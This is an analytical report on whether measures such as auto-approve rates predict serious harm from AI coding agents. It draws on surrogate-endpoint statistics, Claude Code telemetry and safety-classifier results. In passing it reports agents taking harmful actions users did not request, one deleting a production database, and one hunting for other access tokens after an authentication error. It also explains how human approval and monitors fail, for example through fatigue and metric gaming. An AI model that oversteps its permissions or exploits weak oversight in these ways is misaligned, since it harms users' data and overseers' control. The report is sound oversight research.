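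No published experiment, including Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, appears to have given two groups the same agent and prompts while varying only whether each group believed a safeguard was in place.

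## What must be true for a change in behaviour to predict a change in harm?

In the running example, auto-approved sessions have 6 serious irreversible incidents per million and manually approved sessions have 2. The two kinds of session mostly come from different people, and people who turn prompts off may be careless in other ways too. So harm won't necessarily go up when the auto-approve rate, q, goes up.

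Suppose the whole difference arises because users who auto-approve also tend to have no backups, and they would lose data just as often if they approved every action by hand. A new safeguard then persuades some careful users to auto-approve, and q doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. An analyst who applies the old rates will forecast a rise from 2.8 incidents per million to 3.6. But the users who switched still have their backups and still have 2 incidents per million, so the overall rate stays at 2.8. The forecast is wrong even though the auto-approve setting correctly identified which users were at risk before the safeguard.

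Medicine has the same problem. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that predict heart failure from electrocardiograms. Even an accurate model can't show whether a drug prevents heart failure if the drug works in a way that doesn't affect the electrocardiogram.

### Prentice's criterion

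In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for replacing an outcome with a proxy. Once an analyst knows the proxy, knowing who received the treatment must add no further information about the outcome:

Y ⊥ T | S

T is the treatment, S is the proxy, Y is the outcome, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The treatment must also affect both the proxy and the outcome, and the proxy must be related to the outcome.

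For an AI agent, T is whether the user has the safeguard, S is whether a session is auto-approved, and Y is whether it ends in a serious incident. The criterion requires auto-approved sessions to be equally dangerous with and without the safeguard, and the same for manually approved ones. The safeguard in the running example fails this test because it blocks dangerous actions, which lowers the harm rate in auto-approved sessions from 6 to 3 per million without affecting q. When q doubles, the old rates would imply that harm rises by 0.8 per million, but it actually falls by 0.4.

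The auto-approve rate, q, can meet Prentice's criterion for a valid proxy only if a change affects harm solely through the approval setting. Moving the button that turns prompts off might meet this condition. A classifier or a sandbox would meet it only if it reassured users without protecting them.

A proxy closer to the harm predicts it better. If a vendor counts the dangerous actions that run, a classifier that blocks more dangerous actions will lower the count. But the count would still miss changes in how much harm those actions cause, for example if users who feel protected stop making backups.

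Even a safeguard that blocks nothing can fail the criterion. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides the criterion into two requirements: the treatment's whole effect must pass through the proxy, and nothing unobserved may influence both the proxy and the outcome. The users without backups violate the second requirement. After the careful users switch, half of the auto-approved sessions have a rate of 6 and half have a rate of 2, which averages 4. Auto-approved sessions therefore look safer with the safeguard than without it, although it has protected nobody.

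### Comparing effects across experiments

In the late 1990s, the statisticians Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs helped develop trial-level validation, which compares whole trials instead of patients. Analysts collect many past experiments, measure each treatment's effect on the proxy and on the outcome, and fit a regression that predicts the second effect from the first. For a vendor, each past experiment would supply one change in q and one change in harm. The regression's R² is the share of the variation in the changes in harm that the changes in q explain.

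The mixture formula shows what such a regression would find. Subtracting the harm rate before the safeguard from the rate after it gives

ΔH = −q₀ × (rA − rA′) + (rA′ − rM) × Δq

The first term is the safeguard's direct protection, and the second is the effect of the extra auto-approval. In the running example, ΔH = −0.6 + Δq. If twenty companies with the same starting rates adopted this safeguard and their users reacted differently from one another, all the results would lie on that line. Prentice's criterion would fail at every company, but the change in q would still predict the change in harm perfectly because the regression's intercept accounts for the direct protection.

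Schultzberg (2026) proves in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that neither kind of validity implies the other. Prentice's criterion can hold in every experiment even though the effect on the proxy does not predict the direction of the effect on the outcome. This happens if the link between proxy and outcome is positive in some experiments and negative in others. For example, extra auto-approval might raise harm in a product with a weak classifier and lower it in one whose classifier is more reliable than its users.

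Trial-level validation depends on choosing comparable experiments. Safeguards that only reassure people lie on a different line, ΔH = 4 × Δq. A vendor has to decide which group of past safeguards a new one belongs to, which is hard without already knowing whether the new one works.

Pooling different classes of product change can make a proxy look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes. The proxy predicts nothing within either class, but the pooled data have an R² of 0.81 because one class has higher average effects on both the proxy and the outcome. Analysts therefore need to define the classes before they look at the relationship between the two measures.

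### How large a change in the proxy is enough

Predictions from a regression have a margin of error, so a small effect on the proxy may not show whether the outcome changed. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome even after allowing for that error.

Suppose that past launches of similar safeguards follow the line ΔH = −0.6 + Δq, and that 95% of the actual changes in harm fall within 0.3 of it. A vendor can then conclude that harm fell if q, the auto-approve rate, rose by less than 0.3, and that harm rose if q rose by more than 0.9. But q starts at 0.2 and can't exceed 1, so it can rise by at most 0.8. With this margin of error, the vendor could never conclude from q that a safeguard had increased harm.

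Schultzberg applies the same idea to language-model products. Companies often test a change on a fixed set of tasks before they try it on users, and they would like to skip the user experiment (an A/B test) when the score improves enough. In Schultzberg's example of a support chatbot, the score must rise by 2.94 percentage points for the risk that the change doesn't help users to fall to 10%. This assumes an R² of 0.6 between effects on the score and effects on users. The required rise is 4.84 points at an R² of 0.3 and 1.85 points at 0.9. Even at 0.6, the company can decide on only about 20% of changes from the score alone, and the rest still need an A/B test.

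Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline experiments from the media site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The R² was 0.023, and the threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible change is 100. Measurement error was modest for both clarity and clicks, so it doesn't explain the weak relationship. A more likely reason is that being clear and being tempting are different things. The approval setting and the loss of data are also different things, so a vendor could measure both precisely and still find little connection between them.

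### Combining several proxies

Using several proxies at once can capture more of a safeguard's effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term measures into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. Analysts use historical data to learn how the outcome depends on the short-term measures. They then predict the outcome for everyone in the new experiment and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

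In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than when they used the actual nine-year outcomes, because predicted outcomes leave out much of the random variation. For coding agents, an index for predicting harm might combine the approval setting, the number of dangerous actions that ran, the agent's access to production systems and the age of the latest backup.

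*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

- The experiment assigns the treatment at random, or as good as at random given what analysts know about each person.
- Prentice's criterion holds for the whole set of proxies together.
- The proxies have the same relationship to the outcome in the historical data as in the experiment.

A vendor can guarantee random assignment. Adding proxies makes the second assumption more plausible, since each one may capture another route from the safeguard to harm. The third is hard to meet for AI agents because vendors often replace their models. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, an auto-approved session no longer carries the same risk as in last year's data. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop with industry used "surrogate index" for any function of short-run effects that they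 interpret as a long-run effect, so the name alone doesn't show that anyone checked these assumptions.

In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) simulated experiments in which part of the effect bypasses the proxy. The experiments had 10,000 users, and the true outcome was available for a random fifth of them. Chen compared the surrogate index with PPI++, which also uses predictions but corrects them with the available true outcomes. A valid 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time.

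| Share of the effect that bypasses the proxy | Surrogate index: intervals that contain the true effect | PPI++: intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 95.0% |

When nothing bypassed the proxy, the surrogate index had about a third of the error of an estimate from the true outcomes alone, while PPI++ had about 70%. The index is therefore much more precise when its assumptions hold, but when they fail it can give a wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval. The running example is far outside the range in the table. When q doubles, the effect through q adds 0.8 incidents per million, and the blocking that bypasses q removes 1.2, which is three times the size of the net change of −0.4.

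The assumption is hard to check with data. An analyst can compare the two estimates and distrust the index if they differ by more than chance would explain. In Chen's simulations with 10,000 users, this check usually missed the problem when about 9% to 37% of the effect bypassed the proxy, even though that was enough to make the confidence intervals unreliable. With 100,000 users, the range was about 3% to 16%. More data makes smaller violations detectable, but it also narrows the confidence intervals, so smaller violations can make them unreliable.

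PPI++ avoids this problem but needs enough true outcomes to make the correction. In a sample of 30,000 users from an advertising dataset in which purchases were rare, its intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. In the running example, 30,000 sessions would contain less than 0.1 serious incidents on average.

### Errors that the proxy and the outcome share

Trial-level validation can also find a relationship that doesn't exist. Suppose a vendor runs an A/A test, which randomly assigns users to two groups and gives both the same product. By chance, one group may contain more careless users, who auto-approve more often and also lose more data, so that group will show a higher q and more harm. If the vendor repeats the test many times and plots the results, the points will slope upwards even though none of the tests included a treatment.

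Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, writes the problem as a sum:

observed covariance = covariance of the true effects + covariance of the sampling errors

Only the first part shows whether the proxy predicts what a treatment does. The second part arises because analysts estimate both effects from the same people.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) randomly divided one advertising dataset of 14 million people into 50 "experiments" and found a correlation of 0.42 between the effects on website visits and the effects on purchases. But all 50 slices tested the same advertising on the same population, so the true effects didn't vary between them, and the correlation can only come from shared sampling error. Website visits also predicted the right direction for purchases in all 50 slices, but this amounts to only one success because every slice repeated the same test.

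The size of this error depends on how strongly the proxy and the outcome are correlated across the units that the vendor randomises. In the running example, the correlation between auto-approval and serious harm across single sessions is about 0.001, because nearly all sessions end without an incident whatever the setting. If the vendor could randomise sessions independently, shared error would hardly matter, but it may have to randomise whole companies. If each company has 500,000 sessions, risk varies between companies as much as in the earlier clustering example, and a company's auto-approve rate has a correlation of 0.5 with its underlying risk, then the correlation between the sampling errors is about 0.4. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 made a true R² of 0.60 look like 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 made it look like 0.98.

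Analysts can remove the shared error by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into two halves. They estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other, so chance differences in one half don't influence both estimates. If the experiment's unit is the company, all of a company's users have to go in the same half.

Provenzano found that, in an archive of 262 experiments on a consumer platform, the proxies with the most shared error also tended to have effects that tracked profit best. Subtracting the error therefore made it harder to pick the best of 69 candidates. This is a good reason to keep the error when ranking proxies, but not when judging whether the best one is good enough. When Provenzano scored decisions on the same customers that had informed them, the apparent reward rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

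### Validation needs the missing data

Some proxies have passed these tests. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Meta uses to check whether a proxy's validation sample represents the population, whether the proxy tracks the outcome for individuals, whether it gives the right overall estimate, and whether the relationship between proxy and outcome holds across settings, such as past experiments.

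A team at Meta wanted to know how product changes affected nonpayment, which takes more than 60 days to become clear, so it used a machine-learning model to predict nonpayment immediately. Across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects explained most of the variation in the actual effects (R² = 0.82), with a slope close to 1, and had the right sign in 23. However, when the team predicted the effect in each comparison from the others, the average error was about twice the typical standard error. Meta therefore uses these predictions to decide whether an effect is positive or negative, but not to measure its size. The company altered the published figures to protect confidential data, but preserved the overall pattern.

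Meta could do this because nonpayment is delayed but not rare. After 60 days, it had the true outcome for every experiment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested a surrogate index the same way, by waiting for 18 months of revenue data. Waiting helps much less with serious irreversible incidents, because an experiment with three incidents will still have only three a year later, plus any discovered late.

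This makes validation circular. A vendor wants a proxy because it lacks good measurements of harm, but it needs those measurements to show that the proxy predicts harm. Suppose safeguards typically change the harm rate by about 20% in either direction. By a rough calculation, each experiment then needs about 100 serious incidents, or 18 million sessions per group, for half of the variation in the measured effects to be real rather than noise. Twenty-two such experiments would take nearly 800 million sessions, more than the 512 million needed to test a single safeguard directly in the running example.

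Even then, noise would hide much of the relationship. If only half of the variation in the measured effects on harm is real, a true R² of 0.6 will appear to be at most 0.3. Analysts can correct for this if they know how noisy each estimate is, but the correction is unreliable when the noise is large. In practice, the share that is real can be smaller. In Provenzano's archive, it was only about a tenth for the measured effects on profit, even with a median of 2.25 million customers per group.

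Validating the proxy could still be worthwhile if the vendor used it for many later safeguards. But those safeguards would have to resemble the earlier ones, and the vendor would have to keep checking that the proxy still predicted harm. Schultzberg simulated a company that released product changes without an A/B test whenever their evaluation score was high enough, then altered the simulation so that the highest scores no longer meant benefits for users. The share of these releases that didn't help users rose to 31%, although the release rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. The company still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but these revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When it also tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released without a test, it found the problem in 96% of runs. For serious incidents, each such check would require another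 experiment with many millions of sessions.

Without harm data, the case for a proxy has to come from understanding how the safeguard works. Dean and colleagues say Prentice-style surrogacy can't be tested when nobody observes the outcome in treated patients. For example, an engineer may know that a new setting only removes prompts and blocks nothing, which rules out one way the setting could affect harm other than through q. But they can't tell from the code whether users will also stop making backups.

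### Validating against moderate incidents

A partial solution is to validate the proxy against less serious but more frequent harm. At the earlier example's rate of 100 milder losses per million sessions, an experiment needs half a million sessions in each of its two groups to collect 100 events in total, so 22 experiments need 22 million sessions. Many vendors could do this to learn whether changes in q, or in the number of dangerous actions that run, predict changes in milder losses.

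To draw conclusions about serious harm, the vendor has to assume that a safeguard's effect on moderate incidents predicts its effect on serious ones. Moderate incidents are then a second proxy, which needs its own validation and adds uncertainty. Suppose q explains 60% of the variation in effects on moderate harm, and moderate harm explains 60% of the variation in effects on serious harm. If q is connected with serious harm only through moderate harm, it explains only 36% of the variation in effects on serious harm. Otherwise, it could explain more, or much less. When the two R² values add up to less than 1, q can have no relationship with serious harm, or even a negative one, although both links are positive.

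The assumption is most plausible when moderate and serious incidents start with the same mistakes and differ only by luck. An agent that deletes the wrong directory might destroy a scratch folder or the only copy of a customer's data, and a check that stops such deletions should reduce both by about the same proportion. The assumption is least plausible when the safeguard works on only one kind of loss, as an undo button for local files does, or when users respond by giving the agent access to more valuable systems. If users respond this way, the number of mistakes might stay the same while each one does more damage. Risk compensation could take this form, and that is the case in which the vendor most needs the assumption to hold.

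The moderate incidents also have to come from a fair sample. Meta's attempt to validate classifiers for scam accounts failed partly because most of the accounts that experts had reviewed came from a queue of flagged content, where 31.9% were scams. After Darmon and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the whole platform, the estimated share of scams fell to 3.0%, and the three candidate proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams. Meta rejected all three. A vendor that validates its proxy only on sessions that users reported or a monitor flagged could make the same mistake.

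Detection must also work equally well with and without the safeguard. In an example from Schultzberg, an AI judge was 3 percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version of a product than from the old one. This made a real improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25 points. Reviewing more cases would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Counts based on users' reports have the same weakness, since auto-approval probably makes incidents harder to notice.

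A vendor can partly test the link between moderate and serious harm by dividing incidents into several levels of severity and checking whether past safeguards changed the rate of incidents at each level by the same proportion. If the effect is similar at every level with enough data, it is reasonable to assume it holds one level higher. If the effect shrinks as severity rises, the vendor should expect less protection against the worst incidents than against moderate ones. The vendor can also look directly for a large increase in serious incidents, since detecting a doubling takes only about 9 million sessions per group in the running example.

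## How can a change in a proxy point the wrong way?

A rise in the auto-approve rate, q, lowers harm if auto-approved sessions have become safer than manually approved ones. Analysts usually treat such a rise as bad news because it means people supervise less of the agent's work. A vendor that misreads it could withdraw a safeguard that works, or push users back to a setting that protects them less.

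The safeguard in the running example lowers rA, the harm rate in auto-approved sessions, from 6 to 3 per million. Suppose it lowers rA to 1 instead, and rM, the rate in manually approved sessions, stays at 2. With q at 0.2, the overall rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 per million. If q doubles to 0.4, the rate falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The offset is now −20%, meaning that the change in behaviour adds a fifth to the safeguard's protection instead of cancelling part of it.

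The same doubling of q adds 0.8 incidents per million if the safeguard does nothing and rA stays at 6, adds 0.2 if rA falls to 3, and removes 0.2 if rA falls to 1. The doubling reduces incidents only if rA is below 2, which requires the safeguard to prevent more than two thirds of the harm in auto-approved sessions. Whether Claude Code's classifier would do that depends on which test result is used. If nothing had checked those sessions before, the classifier's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions would leave rA at about 1.0, while the 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests would leave it at 4.9.

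### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can raise a proxy and lower the outcome, even though a higher proxy is associated with a higher outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia described this "surrogate paradox" in 2007. Medical researchers mostly worry about a drug that improves a test result but harms the patient. With q, the paradox can also make a successful safeguard look like a failure.

A positive association between proxy and outcome doesn't guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction, a result that *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) credits to VanderWeele (2013). VanderWeele showed that the paradox requires at least one of these conditions:

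- The treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, in the opposite direction.
- Something else influences both the proxy and the outcome.
- The treatment raises the proxy for different people from those for whom a higher proxy raises the outcome.

The safeguard in the running example blocks dangerous actions, so it affects harm by a route that doesn't go through q. If the people who auto-approve are also the people who don't make backups, then missing backups are an outside influence of the kind VanderWeele describes.

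A mismatch between people is easier to overlook because it doesn't show up in average harm rates. Suppose that rA is 1 and that the manually approved sessions are split evenly between careful reviewers, who have 0.5 incidents per million, and people who accept every prompt, who have 3.5. The average is still 2, but if q doubles, the effect on H depends on whose sessions switch.

The type of work also matters. Sessions that switch to auto-approval may be riskier than sessions that already used it, for instance because users began by auto-approving small fixes and now auto-approve database migrations. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the switching sessions have 3 incidents per million under manual approval and 4 under auto-approval.

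| Sessions that switch | Their rate before | Their rate after | H per million (1.8 before the switch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people who accept every prompt | 3.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| An even mix | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| From careful reviewers | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Riskier work | 3 | 4 | 2.0 |

Because q rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in every row, a vendor can't tell the rows apart without knowing what the users who switched did before, such as how often they refused a prompt, and which tasks they moved. In the row with an even mix, harm falls overall, but each careful reviewer who switches still doubles their own risk. Statisticians have also studied this individual form of the paradox, and in 2021 Ma and colleagues derived bounds on the share of people who may be harmed despite a good result on the proxy.

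*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that rule out the paradox and that analysts can check against observed data. To check them, a vendor would need data on serious incidents, which it lacks. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) covers a case closer to the vendor's, in which an earlier study measured both the proxy and the outcome and a new study measured only the proxy. It assesses how likely the new treatment is to be harmful if the relationship between proxy and outcome has shifted somewhat since the earlier study.

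In the running example, the earlier data would show 4 more incidents per million in auto-approved sessions than in manually approved ones. The sign flips once that gap closes, and a safeguard on auto-approved sessions is meant to close it. So the better the safeguard works, the weaker the assumption that the old relationship still roughly holds.

### Is auto-approval already safer than manual approval?

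The most direct evidence comes from real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

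These are shares of flagged sessions, while rA and rM are rates over all sessions. To convert one into the other, an analyst has to multiply by the share of sessions that the pipeline flags in each mode, which Anthropic didn't report. With invented flag rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the order reverses:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged (invented) | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
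| Flagged harm per 100,000 sessions | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The reversal happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other mode. This is plausible because auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, so a session may contain more actions that could trigger a flag. The pipeline might also flag dangerous attempts that the classifier went on to block, which would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group and dilute its 2.4%. If the pipeline flags both modes equally often, the advantage of auto mode is as large as it looks, and if it flags auto mode less often, the advantage is larger.

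The comparison also depends on whether incidents are counted per session or per amount of work. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If each auto mode session in the table also got 25% more work done than a manual session, auto mode would cause 5.8 incidents while doing the work of 100,000 manual sessions, which is again fewer than manual mode would cause.

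Using a model to grade severity adds another uncertainty. If the model wrongly marked 2% of harmless flagged sessions as serious in both groups, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, so the real gap would be wider than the published one. But error rates that differ between the groups could create a gap. For example, people who leave an agent running may write broader instructions at the start, and the model could treat these as explicit requests for whatever the agent did later. A transcript also doesn't always show whether a deleted database had a backup.

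Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by publishing the two flag rates and having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used. The graders would also need to read some unflagged sessions from each mode.

Anthropic's August experiment with planted commands avoids the selection problem because the testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same commands. The testers let through about eight times as many as the classifier did. If agents attempted such commands equally often in both modes, and nothing else differed, rA would be about an eighth of rM. That estimate applies to clearly dangerous commands and reviewers as inattentive as the testers.

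Outside evaluators have found a much smaller benefit, but against a different baseline. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran coding agents on 682 tasks in which doing what the user asked can leak a credential, delete data or cause similar damage. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. On a second set of 102 tasks, which hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. No human approved or refused any action in these tests, so they don't measure rM. The classifier also ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, and auto mode ran in different software from the agents without approval.

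A human would probably miss hidden harm too. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a database migration with a standard command, but the build file that defines the command also makes it drop three tables. The classifier allowed the command because the command's text matched the request, and a person reading the prompt would see the same text. Wu, Chen and colleagues built an approver that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and checks what changed. In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with this approver cut harm on the tasks with hidden harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Such safeguards can't undo a message that has already left the machine, but they could reduce rA for local damage to well below rM.

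Tests of prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file is meant to take over the agent, provide little evidence about how auto mode compares with human approval. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all permission prompts off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

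Most people approve nearly everything, so auto mode is probably safer than manual approval as they practise it. Nobody has shown that it is safer than careful review. A vendor could measure how well users review by planting dangerous prompts in test sessions for those about to switch to auto mode. If those users catch few of the planted prompts, a rise in q is likely to lower harm.

### A changed default

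The auto-approve rate can also jump without any user choosing to change modes. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Users who had pinned a default mode kept it, and some who had chosen a different default saw a one-time prompt asking whether to switch.

Suppose q was 0.2 before such a change, and 70% of the manually approved sessions came from people who had never changed the setting. All of those sessions switch, and q rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. An analyst studying an unrelated safeguard that launched in the same month might conclude that the safeguard had made users take more risk.

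A new default can also reduce harm without changing q, because bypass mode, which turns off all prompts, and auto mode both count as auto-approval. If bypass sessions have 6 incidents per million and auto mode sessions have 1, moving half of the bypass sessions to auto mode lowers rA from 6 to 3.5. H then falls from 2.8 to 2.3 while q stays at 0.2.

To expose both errors, the vendor can log the exact mode of each session and whether the user, an administrator or the product's default set it. Analysts could then study only the switches that users made themselves. Claude Code can already export permission decisions and mode changes, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

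The default changed at different times for different users, which also helps separate its effect from the safeguard's. Manual approval at first remained the default for enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. If q jumps on each plan when that plan's default changes, and not when the safeguard launches, the default is the more likely cause.

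### A different mix of prompts

An approval rate is an average over every prompt that users see, so it changes when the prompts change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The sandbox mostly removes prompts for routine commands, which people almost always accept.

Suppose 840 of every 1,000 prompts are for routine actions, and users approve 99% of them. The other 160 are for riskier actions, and users approve 85% of those. The overall approval rate is 97%. If a sandbox then removes all the routine prompts, the rate drops to 85%. Users appear to refuse about five times as often, although they are no more careful than before.

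A change in approval rate can also make users look less careful when their behavior hasn't changed. People accept about 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of plans. If a vendor counts both together and plans make up a tenth of the total, the combined approval rate is about 93%. If a new version stops asking users to approve plans, the rate rises to 97%, which could be mistaken for a sign that people have stopped reading what they approve.

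Reporting the rate separately for each type of prompt would reveal both errors. If the mix of types has shifted, analysts can hold it fixed by weighting each type's approval rate by its share before the change. This doesn't work for types that have vanished, because they have no new approval rate. After a sandbox launches, the fair comparison therefore covers only the riskier prompts that remain. Even that comparison can mislead if the remaining commands are more dangerous than before. Planting prompts with identical wording in both periods would avoid this problem.

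### Other forms of supervision instead of approval

Users who stop approving actions individually may supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's more experienced users, for example, auto-approve more sessions but also interrupt more of the agent's turns.

Suppose agents make 1,000 dangerous attempts. Under manual approval, users stop 140 of them by refusing a prompt. After switching to auto-approval, the same users refuse none but interrupt 200. An analyst who looks only at approvals will report that supervision has ended, even though the number of stops has risen by more than 40%. But if half of the interruptions come after the command has finished, only 100 are in time, fewer than the 140 stopped under manual approval. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only nine seconds, so users may have little time to interrupt. Late interruptions may not matter for a deleted draft,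 but supervision has got worse if the harm is irreversible.

The missing measurement is the time of each intervention relative to the action it was meant to stop. Without it, a count of interruptions would also be a misleading proxy. In Claude Code's telemetry, all events that follow from a single user message share an identifier, so an analyst can reconstruct their order.

Containment can also replace approval. Anthropic describes it as controlling what an agent can do, for example with virtual machines and limits on network access, instead of watching what it does. The company recommends bypass mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. A developer who follows this advice auto-approves everything and adds to q, but the agent may not be able to reach anything valuable. Another developer may use the same mode on a laptop that holds the password to a live database. Recording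 whether each session ran in an isolated environment would distinguish these cases.

### A few users with critical access

A proxy's average can stay the same while a small group of users takes on most of the danger. Suppose a company has 1,000 users with equal numbers of sessions, a q of 0.2 and 2.8 serious incidents per million sessions. Ten of these users connect the agent to production systems, and the harm rate in their sessions rises to 300 per million. The company's overall rate becomes 0.99 × 2.8 + 0.01 × 300 = 5.8 per million, about double the earlier rate. If the ten users keep their approval settings, q doesn't change. Even if they start to auto-approve everything, q rises only from 0.200 to 0.208.

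A better measure counts the sessions in which the agent both holds credentials for a critical system and acts without approval. Separate averages for access and approval don't give this number. If the agent holds such credentials in 1% of sessions and acts without approval in 20%, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 1% of all sessions.

Claude Code's telemetry can supply part of the data, since it can export a record of the external services that users connect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that scheduled routines run with every connected credential, and that in some cases a classifier, rather than a person, approves their actions. Analysts should count these routines separately from sessions that someone may be watching.

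But a list of connected services understates what an agent can reach. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. To find out what an agent could have damaged, a company would have to scan the machine for usable credentials, at least for a sample of sessions.

### Proxies that become targets

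A proxy can also fail because people start trying to improve the measure itself, which economists call Goodhart's law. A company that wants to show an auditor how closely humans oversee its agents might count human approvals per session. The easiest way to raise that number is to add prompts for harmless actions, which users then accept without reading.

Anthropic reports that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. The paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose fatigue explains this drop, and a company triples its prompts from 20 to 60 per session. In the worst case, a tired reviewer now sees every dangerous command, so the share that gets through rises from 83% to 95% and rM rises from 2 to about 2.3 per million. The company's customers then lose more data even though the log contains three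 times as many human decisions.

Vendors can manipulate other proxies just as easily. A vendor under pressure to lower its 97% approval rate could ask for permissions that nobody wants to give. A vendor that must show longer reading times could disable the "approve" button for five seconds, but users would look at something else during the delay.

A recorded decision may reflect little of a person's own judgement, even when that person is an expert with plenty of time. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Without knowing this, the participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip determined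 about seven in ten of their choices. Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable, and choosing a statistical method is a different task from checking a shell command. But an auditor who counted human decisions would have found that every participant made all of them. Asking participants how much they had relied on the agent wouldn't have corrected the impression that they had decided for themselves.

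The random assignment shows how far decisions follow the agent. For approval prompts, the equivalent is to plant a dangerous command at a random point and compare how often users accept it with how often they accept a harmless one. If the two rates are nearly the same, the number of approvals is no evidence of oversight. The vendor should change the wording and timing of planted commands often, and keep both secret from the teams whose results depend on the test. Otherwise, users may learn to spot the planted commands and still accept commands that are really dangerous.

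## Have proxies predicted harm in other safety fields?

Researchers in other fields can check their proxies against serious harm because they have records of deaths on roads, in hospitals and at refineries. The four cases here concern car brakes, heart drugs, HIV prevention and industrial injuries. In each, an analyst who relied on a plausible proxy would have misjudged the harm, overestimating it in some cases and underestimating it in others.

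### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) release and reapply the brakes many times a second, so the wheels don't lock and the driver can still steer. A German study from 1986 estimated that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of crashes with injuries or heavy damage.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested whether drivers would cancel this benefit. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Their hypothesis came from risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people accept a certain level of risk and, when given a safety device, take more chances until it no longer makes them safer. The theory therefore predicts a full offset.

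The driving data fitted the theory. In a review of the evidence, the Flemish road-safety research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) reports that drivers with ABS went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. The ABS taxis had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though an analyst with only the driving data would have forecast more accidents.

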